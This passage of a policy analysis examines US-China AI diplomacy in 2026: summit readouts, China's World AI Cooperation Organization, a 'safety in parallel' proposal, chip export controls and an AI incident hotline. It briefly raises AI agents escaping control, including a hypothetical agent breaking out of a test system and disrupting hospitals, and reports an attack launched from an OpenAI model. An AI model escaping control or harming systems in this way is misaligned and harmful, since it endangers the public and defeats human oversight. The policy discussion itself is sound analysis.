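| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue by November; channel for "SI incidents" | AI dialogue in November; channel for AI incidents |
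| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi calls for coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control |

The Shenzhen accounts differ on military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's readout, in which Xi says that AI must always remain under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to the military point and Xinhua left it out, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. The September confusion over "super intelligence" is a reason for caution. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, analysts should attribute it to Bessent.

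BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The site aggregates other outlets' news, and the phrase isn't in the Chinese readout, so the article is weak evidence of a new commitment.

If the specialists did not meet, the chip restrictions or a crowded schedule could explain it equally well. The restrictions reflect a real conflict of interest, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expected them to strain relations. But there is no public sign that Beijing cancelled a session over them, and Xi went ahead with the summit three days after they appeared. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

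### What Chinese commentators get wrong about Washington

Chinese state media have often presented AI safety as an American pretext for holding China back, since at least the Geneva talks. Experts quoted at the time in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) said that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation. Amodei's September essay and the views of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, lend this view some support. McGuire wants a dialogue that leads to limits on China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities, while Washington also tightens export controls to keep the largest possible lead.

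The theory that American concern about AI safety is a pretext for slowing China fails as a general account of American motives. Washington now tests American models before release under a voluntary programme, which a government that cared only about slowing China would have no reason to do. Many American safety researchers also worried about losing control of AI long before Chinese models were competitive. Some influential Americans do want both safety and a permanent lead over China. But a Chinese official who concludes that the safety concern is fake will overlook the Americans who would gladly discuss testing methods without asking for anything in return.

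Chinese commentators also claimed in July 2026 that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was winning the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). The best American models were ahead then and still are. Trump and Bessent had both said in May that America was ahead, and Trump added that Xi had been "very surprised" by American progress. Each side was telling its public that the other was negotiating from weakness. A government that thinks its rival needs a deal more will tend to wait for concessions. Washington's fear about Chinese AI instead concerns cyberattacks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in them, according to AsiaOne.

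Chinese readers can also mistake the United States for a single actor. Domestic politics may explain the timing of a chip restriction three days before a summit better than a deliberate White House signal to Xi would. The Commerce Department issued the restriction in the middle of a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip policy before playing down the difference. Yuyuan Tantian avoids treating the country as a single actor in its interview with a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could begin building trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

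### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, launched it a year later, and ratified its founding agreement in November 2026. Chinese officials present it as a service to poorer countries, which have few AI companies of their own and little say in AI rules. Many in Washington see it as a bid for influence. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

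Evidence supports both readings, and both can be true. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese companies publish most of their models openly, partly to embed them in other countries' technology. A ministry in a poor country that builds its services on a free Chinese model gets something useful, but it may also come to depend on Chinese engineers and on a model that avoids certain political subjects.

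China also had a defensive reason to start its own organisation. The governments that set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 left China out. Some G7 members have since discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, and ten countries have signed the declaration that Mao Ning criticised. It would be odd to call China's organisation a power grab while treating an American-led coalition as ordinary diplomacy. China has also been inconsistent, since it wanted the UN to be the main channel when it spoke in Geneva but has since promoted a separate body.

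How the organisation operates will be better evidence of its purpose than its launch. If members can spend its money on non-Chinese products, outvote Beijing on technical standards and publish safety tests that embarrass Chinese companies, it will look more like a service to its members. If it mostly distributes Chinese models, training and standards, it will look more like a way to extend Chinese influence.

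The dispute could easily affect the bilateral talks. When a Chinese official asks for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, an American who sees the organisation as a power grab will take the request as an attempt to recruit for it. The official may only be repeating China's long-standing position on the UN. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by handling the Chinese organisation and the American-led coalition separately from the bilateral dialogue.

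### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI to protect its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to warn each other about new threats and to share methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required.

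Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan would accept an adversary having a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would withhold techniques with a worse balance. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

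The proposal does not require trust in Beijing's promises. Sheehan argues that when officials discuss a risk in detail, they soon reveal whether they have thought seriously about it. This makes it less likely that each side, lacking information, will assume the other has abandoned safety to move faster.

The parallel approach assumes that Chinese leaders see some AI risks as a threat to China itself and will act on them at home. If they don't, the United States would have shared some of its testing methods and received only talks in return, and it might become less cautious without good reason. Sheehan's way of judging seriousness also has a weakness, because expertise and authority often sit in different Chinese institutions. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory could impress an American delegation while the CAC went on testing chatbots mainly for content. The delegation might then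 mistake the laboratory's seriousness about AI risk for the government's.

The plan could also be too modest. If Beijing would accept a mutual, verifiable limit, a dialogue that avoids negotiation might never reveal this. Sheehan concedes that modest goals may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

Exchanging test scores carries a further risk because the scores would show each side how far ahead or behind it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know how close the race is can become more reckless. Officials would therefore do better to exchange testing methods.

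### Why most proposals leave out chips

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all reject a bargain in which Washington would loosen its export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, such as limits on open models. Sheehan thinks safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted and would fail, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips.

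The bargain assumes that Beijing badly wants American chips and would keep its word to get them. Beijing may not want them that badly. It has already limited imports of Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for it. Washington would lose more if Beijing broke its word than if it lacked interest, because chips already sold can't be recalled and outsiders would struggle to check what a Chinese company does while it trains a model. Even if Beijing is sincere, the United States might make concessions in exchange for precautions that China would have taken anyway.

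The case for exchanging relief on chip restrictions for promises of caution on AI is stronger than its critics allow. Beijing may take the risks seriously but fear that caution would leave it further behind. If so, some relief could ease that fear enough for it to act cautiously, and refusing to negotiate over chips would remove the one thing that might change its decision. The case depends on a way to verify the promises, which doesn't yet exist.

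Excluding chips from the talks also rests on the assumption that Beijing will discuss safety while Washington tightens export controls. If it won't, Chinese officials will use the meetings to protest, as they did in Geneva, or stop coming. Beijing kept talking about AI in September and November despite the controls, which is mildly encouraging.

McGuire's plan requires Beijing to accept limits on its AI while China is behind and chip restrictions are tightening. If Chinese leaders suspect that safety is a pretext, a proposal like this will confirm their suspicion.

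### A hotline for AI incidents

The incident channel is the proposal closest to being implemented. A report from Tsinghua University warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an AI agent broke out of a Chinese company's test system and disrupted American hospitals, a quick call from Beijing could persuade Washington that it was an accident and help the hospitals' engineers stop it.

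Sing Tao Daily (2026) reports that Bessent wants the two governments to agree on the main risks the channel would cover, such as agents that escape control. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would add agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and the use of models by non-state actors. His proposal assumes Beijing would apply these red lines to its own hackers and spies. If Beijing signed but continued their operations, Washington might lower its guard against them. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until regular meetings have restored some trust.

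Any US-China channel for reporting AI incidents depends on Chinese officials learning of an incident early, having permission to report it and answering calls. There is reason to doubt all three. A company that fears punishment may hide an accident from its regulator, and the regulator may wait for the leadership's approval before telling foreigners. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China refused. If American officials expect a warning and get none, they may take the silence as proof of an attack, in which case the channel would do more harm than having none.

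*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Officials who already know each other are more likely to answer, and each side can learn how long the other normally takes to respond. Routine contact won't help if Beijing decides that silence serves it better, as it did over the balloon.

A channel also does nothing until an incident happens. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be harder for Washington than for Beijing, which already requires tests before a public launch, though most of them are about content.

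Like Chinese officials, American officials would have to learn of an accident from a private company, decide how much to reveal to a rival, and report it quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came from an OpenAI model, so the first call on the new line could well go from Washington to Beijing.
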